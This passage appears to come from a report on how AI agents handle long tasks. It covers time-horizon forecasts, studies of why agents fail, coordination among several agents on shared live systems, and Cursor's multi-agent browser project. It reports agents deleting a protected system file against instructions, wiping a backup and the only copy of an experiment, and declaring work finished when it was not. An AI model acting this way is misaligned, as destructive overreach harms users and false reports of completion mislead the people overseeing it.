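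The gap may be much larger in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives Naam's real-world horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google.

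These ratios should be read with some caution. Naam did not have METR measurements for the models in question and inferred them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, perhaps because the request is unclear or the data does not exist. If 15% of an organization's tasks are like this, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. For the agent with the 40-hour horizon, that would cut the 80% horizon from 8 hours to about 1.6 hours. Impossible tasks could thus account for a factor of five, a large part of the gap but far from all of it. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI also tried six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. METR has begun to test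 the effect on researchers directly. Its *Notas de investigación* describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to different models.

People who take the trend more seriously can reply that sceptics have underestimated it before. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought that forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. If the press figure of one working week is right, the horizon passed 24 hours well before the end of the year but had not reached 100 by the November update. Other forecasts have been too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025, when GPT-5's was a little over two.

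Cotra's concession shows that it is unwise to bet against progress on well-specified software tasks, but not how quickly other abilities will follow. If horizons in everyday work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap, or roughly five doublings, would mean a delay of about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one, so on those figures the gap is widening. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but a few more such reports could show whether horizons in everyday work are merely behind or are also growing more slowly.

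Cotra also questions whether the time horizon remains meaningful for projects of several weeks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide because each step depends on the result of the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and most projects that take years consist of many smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might split a large project into pieces of that size and assign them to others. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

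Research tasks vary in how easily they can be divided. The thousands of tuning runs in a fair comparison of optimizers would take one person a very long time, but they split easily into short, similar jobs. METR would not count them as one long task, just as it does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task. Working out why an optimizer's advantage disappears in larger models is much harder to divide, because each experiment depends on the results of earlier ones. An agent with a long enough time horizon for every tuning run could still be unable to complete that investigation.

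## Why do agents fail on work that lasts days?

Time horizons show how fast success rates fall as tasks get longer, but not why. To find the causes, several research groups have examined the records of thousands of runs. They found that agents lost track of instructions, built on early mistakes, misjudged time, stopped too soon and kept retrying the same idea. Some of these weaknesses come from the model and others from the scaffold, which is usually easier to change.

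Most runs in these studies lasted minutes or hours, because runs of several days are expensive to repeat. Many of the models are also at least a year old. The studies are therefore better evidence of how agents fail than of how often the newest agents fail.

### Gradual decline or sudden collapse?

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks in controlled increments to see where agents fail. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes extra actions. They lengthened tasks either by inserting steps that an agent can't skip, such as permission checks, or by combining several independent tasks into one. In more than 3,100 runs, agents browsed the web, worked in an operating system, queried databases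 and controlled a simulated robot. The main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

As tasks were extended, success rates mostly held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on web tasks and after more extensions on operating-system and database tasks, while robot tasks became much harder almost at once. If every added part carried the same risk of failure, success rates would fall fastest at the beginning. A later sharp drop suggests that the risk grows with task length, although the added parts may have been harder than the original ones.

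The mix of failures also changed as tasks grew longer, with planning errors and memory failures coming to dominate. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failed runs into seven types, and checked its judgements against a person's on 40 of them. In one planning error, an agent deleted a database backup before the data transfer had finished. Across all failures, though, memory problems and false assumptions together made up only 27.5%, so a better memory would not have prevented most of them.

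### Lost and ignored instructions

Compaction can remove information that an agent needs later. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction may leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. In the optimizer comparison, a summary might include the fact that a high learning rate made AdamW's loss diverge but omit that the run used a corrupted data file. The agent would then avoid a learning rate that could have strengthened the baseline, and the new optimizer would look better than it is.

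Agents sometimes fail to act on an instruction that is still in their context window. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was told early on not to modify sensitive system files. It later wrote and ran a script that deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. Agents can also lose track of the original request when the user sends new messages. According to OpenAI, earlier models sometimes treated guidance given during a task as a new goal, and Astra is better at avoiding this.

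Better storage only helps an agent recover missing text. In Codex, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for requirements or test results it didn't write down. Newer models also read long texts more accurately. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Astra scored 100% on an OpenAI recall test with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), and 96.3% with up to a million. But a model is prompted for the information in a recall test, while an agent on a long job has to realize without a prompt that an old rule applies.

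Keeping more text isn't always better, either. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a benchmark that has agents play the same board game repeatedly, five models were tested with the text compacted either at 250,000 tokens or when the context window was about 90% full. Only Claude Fable 5 did worse with early compaction, by 11.9 percentage points. GPT-5.5 did 13.3 points better with it, a gain of nearly three of the game's 21 objectives. For some models, a very full window apparently hurts performance more than a summary with gaps does.

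### Early mistakes that later steps build on

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs. These were 1,851 attempts at tasks in a computer terminal, 565 at SWE-bench bug fixes and 102 at bioinformatics analyses. The terminal and bug-fixing runs averaged about 30 steps, and some runs reached 200. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any solution. Language models then sorted the terminal and bug-fixing mistakes by type and judged whether each was new or a consequence of an earlier one.

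The most common mistakes mostly resulted from earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45.1% of the 6,967 mistakes, but only about a third of these faulty actions were new mistakes, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. For example, an agent might wrongly assume that a library is installed and then issue ten commands that fail. A simple count would include ten faulty actions and one false assumption, even though the assumption caused all ten. Reasoning or planning errors were the first mistake in 46% of the runs that went wrong. The exact shares are uncertain because two judge models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

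In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In the terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of this jump would appear even if mistakes never caused other mistakes, because they cluster in runs where the task is hard or the model is weak. The figures imply that streaks of wrong steps are short, averaging about 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in the terminal tasks. Agents usually return to steps that are sensible in themselves, but the damage from the first mistake remains. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the final step looked correct.

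After a first mistake, agents failed the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. When they did notice, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

Recovery depended heavily on the kind of work. In bug fixing, the agents' reasoning showed no sign that they had noticed the mistake 76% of the time, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. On the terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but succeeded only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since tests can expose a bug that the agent missed and confirm the repair. The two groups of runs also differed in other ways, but the benefit of detailed test results on StaminaBench is consistent with this explanation. On the bioinformatics tasks, agents tended to miss their mistakes and leave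 them uncorrected. An optimizer comparison provides little feedback that would reveal a mistake, because a poorly tuned baseline produces no error message.

Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs. Some mistakes are impossible to repair. In one task that the benchmark still counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute.

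### A poor sense of time

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a robot's mapping software, with a time limit of 90 minutes. Each task consists of several subtasks, and a program scores partial progress from 0 to 1, with 0.95 counting as a pass. On average, a run took 88.9 minutes, 9.8 million tokens and 239 episodes (rounds in which the model acts and sees the result). The average pass rate was 6.4%. Grok 4.5 did best, passing 13 tasks (28.3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol passed seven.

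Li and colleagues classified how 660 unsuccessful runs ended, and 79% ran out of time while the agent was still working. They conclude that agents can take many correct steps in a row but can't budget their time well enough to finish. The timeouts alone don't establish this, because many tasks may have been too big for 90 minutes. Runs that timed out had average scores between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model, so most were far from finished. The researchers had also adjusted the tasks until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro under the same time limit.

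*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) provides better evidence about how agents use their time. It contains five tasks built from papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025. The agent receives each paper's data, evaluation code and baselines, but not its new method, and has to invent its own method that beats the strongest baseline. An agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt.

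It beat the baseline in 1 of these 15 attempts. On average, it produced valid results for only 26.5% of the subtasks, most of which require running the method on another dataset or in another setting. These results are for a model from August 2025, and current models would probably do much better.

The one success came on a task from an ICML 2025 Spotlight paper about explaining predictions from time series. The agent had the highest average over two measures, but it beat the paper's own method on only one of them. It scored 0.589 on the first measure, against the paper's 0.463. On the second it scored 0.525, below both the paper's 0.602 and the baseline's 0.573.

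Most progress came in the first nine hours. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the results did not improve, because the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. In one run it sent more than 55 messages to check on a training job without realizing that the job had stalled, though the log kept showing the same line. In another it took empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled three jobs after 52 minutes. Telling the agent to be more patient would have helped in the second case but made the first worse. The agent needed to know roughly how long such jobs normally take and have a way to check whether they were doing anything.

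Failing to notice a stalled job wastes more time as experiments get longer. An agent that starts a two-day training run and checks only whether the process exists could lose both days if the run stalls.

### Stopping too soon

In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, agents ended 124 runs themselves before completing the task. In 14 of these, the agent had already scored at least 0.75, which Li and colleagues call a "false finish". Seven models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Others gave up much earlier, such as Kimi K2.6, whose average score was 0.11 when it stopped.

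The benchmark's design makes agents likely to declare a task finished when it isn't. The visible checks cover file formats and a few simple examples, but most of the score depends on hidden cases with missing values, renamed fields or rotated images. Stopping when the visible checks pass would be enough for many bug fixes, but to do better here, an agent has to think of harder cases and test them itself.

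In research, the equivalent is stopping at the first favorable result. An agent might find that the new optimizer ends 0.01 below AdamW and write up the comparison with most of its computing budget unused, even though more runs could have shown that the gap was noise. In experiments described later, agents working on open research questions also left budget unused and rarely abandoned a failing approach.

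### Learning from earlier attempts

The agents in ResearchGym often kept trying the same approach, whereas a person who spends a week on a problem usually comes to understand it better. In more than 20 runs on a task to teach a model new categories without making it forget old ones, agents always combined small trainable add-ons with a penalty for changing important weights. They gave these methods different names, such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA. The prompt had encouraged them to search the literature for ideas, but they rarely did.

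Epoch AI designed EBR-bench to test learning more directly. Agents play the opening segment of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned good strategies in training. The segment has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Agents get the rules and a folder for notes. They are told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs will count, so they can use the earlier ones to experiment.

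Epoch AI published the first results in July, in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). Over up to 30 playthroughs, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat and far below an expert player's 20 objectives. The agents also experimented little. Each playthrough starts with a choice among 32 broad types of card deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, but models spent 50% to 100% of their practice playthroughs on a single type.

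Poor notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch AI gave the agents a strategy guide, scores rose by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the agents also had trouble using good advice. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

By October, Epoch AI had begun to see models improve with practice. It now compared a model's better score from the last two of ten playthroughs with its better score from a separate run of only two. With the extra practice, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one setting, and other leading models completed two to three more. An outside audit in July had found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI says more capable models have since taken better notes.

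Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same approach. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of one trick.

A still newer result reverses the July finding. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The comparison with humans is rough because the starting points differ. Epoch AI used the first two playthroughs as the starting point for the 13 people, who knew these would not count, but used a separate run for the models, in which they had to score right away. If people held back at first, their measured improvement is too large and the models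 are even closer to them than the title suggests.

Other tests show agents learning during a run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution in the test's small, unfamiliar games. On EdgeBench, which has 134 tasks and runs of 12 to 72 hours, Doubao (2026) reports that agents use feedback to improve their work, sometimes after a long period without progress. But its curves show each agent's best score so far, which can never fall, so even an agent making random changes would produce a rising curve. The curves are therefore weaker evidence of learning than EBR-bench's comparison between two and ten playthroughs.

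An agent gets fewer chances to practice research than to practice a game. The rules of Earthborne Rangers stay the same, and an agent can play it ten times in one experiment. A research team may be able to afford only one large training run, and what the team learns from it may not apply to the next model.

### Is the model or the scaffold to blame?

The clearest way to tell whether the model or the scaffold causes a failure is to change one and keep the other fixed. Epoch AI did this with compaction, and GPT-5.5 gained 13.3 points, which shows that a scaffold setting can hold a model back. But the same change hurt Claude Fable 5, so the best setting depends on how well the model handles long text. When an agent ignores an instruction that is still in its context window, the failure is harder to blame on storage. A scaffold could repeat instructions at intervals, but someone would have to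 know in advance which ones the agent would ignore.

The evidence suggests that agents' poor sense of time comes from the model. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their GPT-5 agent a tool for running jobs in parallel, checking on them and setting timeouts. The agent averaged 0.13 of the withheld method's score with the tool and 0.39 without it. These averages come from only a handful of runs, but the agent can be seen misreading the tool's output in the records. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex reached 0.62 and completed 62.6% of the subtasks, but it used a different model and scaffold and had twice the time and money, so we can't tell which of these differences helped.

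To test whether the agent merely lacked good ideas, the researchers also told it the central idea of each withheld method. Its average score rose to 0.53 and it completed 56.2% of the subtasks, but it still didn't beat the baselines. On one task, it correctly described a method for generating artificial training data, then ran an implementation that never generated any. GPT-5 evidently had trouble carrying out ideas as well as finding them.

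Early mistakes involve both the model and the software around it. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern of failure in four scaffolds and conclude that the scaffold makes little difference. The scaffolds did not all run on the same tasks, so this is weaker evidence than a test that changed only the scaffold. The most common first mistakes are errors of reasoning or planning, which suggests a limit of the model, but software outside the agent can catch some of their consequences. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to find mistakes in the record of a run. Using Scout to choose among several attempts at each task raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%, and on SWE-bench from 75.6% to 78.0%, with no change to the agents. The Terminal-Bench gain required five complete attempts per task. That is practical for a job of an hour, but a job that occupies a cluster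 for a week would need five weeks of cluster time.

The failure to learn from practice looks most like a limit of the model, and it has begun to ease. In July, Epoch AI replaced its simple scaffold with Claude Code and Codex and saw no significant improvement. Newer models' scores later began to rise with practice, even though the models still had little more than a folder of notes to learn from.

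## What goes wrong when several agents change the same live system?

When several agents share mutable state, such as the jobs and settings on a cluster, an agent may act on a value that someone else has changed since the agent read it. This is called a stale read, and it can happen even if the agent remembers everything it has read.

Language-model agents are prone to stale reads, in which an agent relies on a value that has since changed. The copy in the agent's context window doesn't update, so the agent won't know about the change until it reads the value again or receives a message. The agent may also think for minutes between reading a value and acting on it. The same problem has existed in databases since the 1970s, over much shorter intervals, and several research groups have tried to adapt the database solutions to agents.

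### Two successful agents and a broken system

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs services across a group of machines. Each service runs from an image, a packaged version of its program. A faulty update had left three services, including one called geo, on a bad image. Agent A had to find every affected service and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo, a copy of the service that would later receive a small share of live traffic as a trial. The canary was supposed to use the same image as geo.

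| Time | What happened | Image of geo | Image of the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services and finds three on the bad image | bad | no canary yet |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | bad | no canary yet |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary from the image it read | bad | bad |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services on its list | good | bad |

Both agents reported success, but the canary was still on the bad image. No alarm went off, because the canary would not run until the release began.

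Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided this. If A had gone first, B would have copied the good image. If B had gone first, the canary would have started on the bad image, but A would then have found four affected services instead of three and repaired them all.

Tasks that run at the same time are serializable if running them one at a time, in some order, would have produced the same outcome. Lyu and colleagues also require that each agent saw what it would have seen in that order. No order fits the canary case, because A's list could lack the canary only if A went first, and B could copy the bad image only if B went first.

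Serializability guarantees that the outcome matches running the tasks one at a time in some order, but not necessarily the order the team wants. Suppose agent B copies AdamW's learning rate from a shared settings file and starts a two-day comparison with a new optimizer. An hour later, agent A replaces the rate in the file with a better one. B's comparison is unfair to AdamW, but the outcome is the same as if B had finished before A began, so the two tasks are serializable. A team that wants B to use the better rate has to require that A goes first.

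### Why three common remedies fall short

The simplest remedy is to let only one agent work at a time, which is safe but slow. The canary case took 50.2 seconds when the agents worked in turn and 31.8 seconds when both worked at once. On a research cluster, the wait could be days.

Another common remedy is to have each agent work on separate files, as Claude Code's agent teams are instructed to do. But the agents in the canary case never changed the same thing, since A repaired existing services and B created a new one. The problem came from what they read, and agents often need to read far more than they change.

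Many coding projects instead give each agent its own copy of everything and merge the results at the end. Merging tools such as Git compare lines of text, so they would find no conflict between a repaired service and a new one. They can also miss conflicts in code, such as when one agent changes how a function works and another writes new code that relies on the old behavior. And a live cluster or production database usually can't be copied. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that such systems need a redesign because most are built for clients that work at human speed and are mostly right. It proposes giving agents lightweight private copies to experiment in, and accepting an agent's writes only if what it read is still true.

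### Why database methods are expensive for agents

Databases have two standard ways to keep simultaneous tasks serializable. In two-phase locking, a task locks each item before reading or changing it and keeps the locks until it finishes. Several tasks can share a lock for reading, but a task has to wait to change an item until no other task holds a lock on it.

In the canary case, both agents began by reading much of the cluster. A then needed to change geo, which B had locked for reading, and B needed to add a service to the group that A had locked. After about 16 seconds they were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The software cancelled B's work to let A continue, and B restarted once A had finished. The run took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer than taking turns.

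Optimistic concurrency control uses no locks. Each task runs as if it were alone, and the software checks at the end whether anything the task read has changed. If so, the task starts over. In the canary case, A's repairs invalidated B's reads, so B lost about 32 seconds of work in a run that took 63.7 seconds. Standard optimistic control also keeps a task's changes in a private buffer until the final check. An agent repairing a cluster can't do that, because its commands have to take effect before it can see whether they helped.

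Both methods suit databases because a database task typically lasts milliseconds. Suppose that once every ten minutes on average, at random times, someone changes an item that a task has read. A task that lasts $t$ minutes then has an $e^{-t/10}$ chance of finishing undisturbed. A 10-millisecond database task would have to start over about once in 60,000 attempts. An agent that works for five minutes would have to start over 39% of the time, and one that works for half an hour would need about 20 attempts on average. Locks would avoid the repeated work, but everyone else would have to wait half an hour for the locked items.

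Agents also read more than they need. They search whole repositories and list every service before they start, so they lock more items under one method, and more of their reads can be invalidated under the other. Many of these conflicts are harmless. If another agent adds a line to a log that B once looked at, B's plan is still sound, but a database can't distinguish this from a harmful conflict.

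### Notices and repairs instead of locks

A language model can often judge whether a change matters to its plan, and CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, relies on this. CoAgent sits between the agents and the live system, and gives the agents a fixed order before they start. If an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent of the new value. The later agent then decides whether the change affects its work and redoes only the parts that depended on the old value.

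The fixed order prevents an endless exchange of notices. Suppose two numbers, $x$ and $y$, both start at 8. One agent must set $x$ to half of $y$, and the other must set $y$ to half of $x$. If both act at once, $x$ and $y$ become 4. If each agent then learns that the number it used has changed, both try again and get 2, then 1, and so on without end. With a fixed order, only the second agent responds, setting $y$ to half of the new $x$. The run ends with $x$ at 4 and $y$ at 2, the same result as if the agents had taken turns.

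An agent must also not see changes by agents that come after it in the order, so CoAgent gives it an older copy or a recorded result. If neither exists, CoAgent temporarily undoes the later changes. It does the same when two agents change the same item in the wrong order. Every change therefore needs an undo action prepared in advance. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves its contents. Emails and payments can't be undone, so CoAgent holds them until every earlier agent has finished.

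In the canary case, A came first in the order. When A repaired geo, B received a notice, read geo's image again and saw that only the canary's image depended on the old value. B corrected the canary's image with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's repair. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, one second longer than without coordination. A needed no notice about the canary because, in the chosen order, the canary did not exist yet when A acted.

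### Results on ten pairs of tasks

Lyu and colleagues tested the methods on ten tasks from existing single-agent benchmarks. Five were office tasks, such as managing calendars and customer records, and five were operations tasks that involved repairing live services. For each task, they wrote a second one designed to conflict with it. Two agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash then attempted each pair ten times under each method. A run passed if the outcome matched the result of doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

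| Method | Speed (taking turns = 1) | Tokens used (taking turns = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 | about 1 |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | well above 1 |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs passed. Locking and optimistic control passed far more often but lost almost all the speedup from working in parallel. Locking caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run, and optimistic control caused 0.95 restarts. CoAgent kept most of the speedup, and its pass rate was about 5 percentage points lower than when agents took turns. In five of its 100 runs, an agent received notice of a change and wrongly decided that it did not matter.

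The 13% shows that agents rarely avoid a collision by themselves when one is likely. Every pair was designed to collide, so the figure does not measure how often uncoordinated agents fail in practice.

None of the ten pairs comes from research, where repairs can take much more time and computing. B fixed the canary in seconds because changing an image is quick. If B had started a two-day training run with an outdated setting, an early notice would save most of the work, but after a notice on the second day B would have to start almost from scratch. An undo action can stop a training job but can't recover the computing time already used.

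CoAgent's guarantee also covers only tools that declare what they read and change, which an ordinary command line does not. Lyu and colleagues therefore had another agent write suitable tools as needed. Over 71 operations tasks, it built 25 tools, including 12 that change the cluster, and found a working undo action for all 12. Agents with these tools solved 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents with a plain command line. The researchers attribute this gain to the tools' hints about what to check, and it has little to do with concurrency.

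*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), a study of 900 sessions with the older model GPT-4o, reports better results for locking, which eliminated stale reads in every test. The study recommends locking where wasted model time is worse than missed collaboration. But this version of locking avoids delays by silently dropping any action that conflicts with another agent's, which leaves some work undone.

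The same study tested snapshot isolation, in which agents work from a consistent picture of the data and the software checks for conflicts when they write. It missed three cases in which one agent read a ticket and handed the matter on before another agent revised the ticket. The first agent had written nothing, so the software never checked what that agent had read. The same problem could arise if a research agent reads a results file and reports the numbers to a colleague before another agent changes the file.

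### Checking what an agent has read

Two simpler systems check for stale reads each time an agent saves something, so a conflict costs one edit instead of a whole task. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built one for code, called STORM. All agents share one workspace, and every file $g$ has a version number $v_g$ that goes up with each change. STORM accepts an edit only if

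$$v_g^{\text{read}} = v_g^{\text{now}} \quad \text{for every file } g \text{ the agent has read.}$$

Liu and colleagues call this local state consistency because files the agent never read can change freely. If the check fails, STORM rejects the edit and sends the agent the current text and a list of changed files. The check can raise false alarms, for instance when two agents work on different functions in the same file. It also can't block changes an agent makes through the command line.

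The researchers tested STORM on 16 Python libraries from Commit0, an existing benchmark in which agents rewrite a library's deleted code so that the original tests pass. With four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each library's tests. Agents working in separate copies of the code passed 63.8%, and a single agent passed 66.4%. But with Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the single agent had a higher average than STORM, by 4.8 and 2.0 percentage points, although STORM passed more tests in total because it did better on some large libraries.

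Liu and colleagues also used PaperBench, in which agents reproduce machine-learning papers. This is the closest any of these systems comes to research, but the agents only had to write the code, which a language model graded without running the experiments. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM scored 74.1, compared with 72.7 for separate copies and 68.7 for a single agent. The lead over separate copies is too small to mean much, and it comes from one of the 20 papers, on which STORM scored 95.6 and separate copies 46.7. On the other 19, separate copies did better by about one point on average. STORM's leads were larger with the other two models, at 3.4 and 10.7 points.

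*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) applies a similar check to shared text. Agents fetch and save documents through a server, which records the versions they fetch, so they don't have to declare what they read. The server rejects an agent's save if any of the other documents it fetched has since changed. In one test, four agents running GPT-4o-mini planned the parts of a data pipeline, such as storage and monitoring. Without the check, 590 of 639 saves relied on at least one outdated document, compared with none of 638 with it.

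However, the server has no access to an agent's reasoning. In another test, only 26.1% of an agent's references to shared documents matched a request it had made in the same step, and the rest came from its conversation history. The server's record of earlier requests covers many of these, but Khan could not establish how many.

The check that prevents stale reads also did not improve the output. When each agent had its own document, a language model judged all 300 results coherent with the check and all 300 coherent without it. When four agents wrote to the same document, the judge found contradictions in 100% of results with the check and 85.6% without. The check made agents retry until most of their contributions were in, including those that contradicted each other. Khan had not compared this judge with human readers, and a judge that calls every result coherent may be missing problems.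 But the results suggest that many stale reads are harmless.

Neither check would necessarily have caught the canary problem. When B created the canary, geo still had the image that B had read, so B's change would have passed. When A made its repairs, the three services on its list had not changed, so the repairs would have passed too. The canary was new, so it had no earlier version to compare. To catch the problem, the software would have had to check whether the list of services itself had changed since A read it.

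*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) identifies what to check as the open question. Databases, web servers and Kubernetes can already reject a change if a given condition fails. For the canary, a useful condition would be that no service is still on the bad image when A finishes. Checking this is more precise than checking everything A has read, but someone has to think of the condition beforehand.

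### Bad timing or poor teamwork?

In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures that look like poor communication between agents are really concurrency failures. For example, one agent may write code that calls a function while another is renaming it. They limit the claim to systems where agents share data while they think. They argue that better models won't be enough to prevent these failures, because the chance of a conflict approaches certainty as the number of agents grows.

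Yang and colleagues' estimate of how common such failures are is weak. It relies partly on MAST, an earlier audit that attributed 36.9% of failures in multi-agent systems to "inter-agent misalignment". Yang and colleagues attribute this whole category to stale reads and inconsistent state, but *ToMAS* (2026) describes it as covering any failure to track, interpret or respond to what other agents know, intend or are supposed to do. An agent that ignored another agent's question would count, even if no shared data had changed. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a larger share of failures, about 42%, came from how people had specified the task or designed the system, for example by leaving roles unclear.

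Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 37.2% of failures came from submitting an answer too early. They blame this on the lack of points where agents wait for each other, but agents working alone also stop too soon. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks can't separate concurrency failures from failures of ability.

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for the rival account in *CooperBench*. They gave two agents different features to add to the same codebase, each in its own copy, and let the agents message each other. Software then merged the changes and ran the tests for both features. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25% of the 652 tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features. In a smaller test, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

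The researchers read 50 failures to find their causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for instance when a question went unanswered. Messages made conflicting edits less common but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use, a problem that a lock would not have prevented.

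These failures are still partly related to concurrency, though. An agent working in its own copy can't see whether its partner has done what it promised. In one case, an agent said it had added a check to a function and its partner relied on this, but the check was missing after the merge. In a shared workspace, the partner could have looked for the check. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because the causes often interact, so any percentage for "concurrency" depends partly on how the researchers count.

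Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative than labels, and they give some support to each account. In the studies reported in *Global Coherence* (2026), changing how the models reasoned did not remove the predicted team failures, but making the system keep track of the missing information did. STORM's results give more support to the rival account. Its agents also leave short comments in the code explaining the purpose of each change. When Liu and colleagues removed these comments but kept the version check, the average score fell from 82.5% to 70.9%, erasing more than half of STORM's lead over separate copies. The share of all tests passed fell from 46.2% to 26.6%, almost as low as the 24.6% for separate copies. Knowing the purpose of other agents' changes apparently mattered at least as much as having the latest version of their files.

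Timing does not fully explain even the canary case. A's final check listed the new canary, but A dismissed it as outside the incident it had to fix. A more careful agent could have looked at the canary's image, contrary to Lyu and colleagues' argument that a stronger model would have acted no differently. But more care from A would not have helped if B had created the canary just after A's final check, using the image B had read earlier.

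## How do large agent projects share code, machines and records?

CoAgent and STORM coordinated only a few agents at a time. Some companies have put hundreds of agents on one project, and their engineers got the best results by dividing the work so that agents shared as little as possible. This is fairly easy with code, which is quick to copy, but much harder with the other things a research group shares, such as machines and records.

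### Cursor's web browser

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, spent several weeks trying to get agents to write a web browser. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs the company tried in turn. A single agent lost track of its work, got stuck on details and reported that it had finished when it was far from done. Several agents with separate tasks produced more code, but the results were not much better because the agents couldn't communicate.

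Cursor then gave a group of agents equal roles and one shared file for recording who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it, and more detailed prompts did not help. Twenty agents got about as much done as one to three. Optimistic concurrency control, which rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent read it, reduced the waiting. But Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project went for long periods without progress.

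Cursor next separated planning from coding. One agent wrote a plan, a second handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the agents could not easily change the plan midway. When Cursor combined planning and supervision in one agent, that agent had too much to do. It paused at random, did the coding itself and declared the project finished too early.

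In the final design, a top-level planner divides the project and can pass large parts to subplanners. Planners write no code. Each worker gets one task and its own copy of the code, has no contact with other workers, and sends its planner a report when it finishes.

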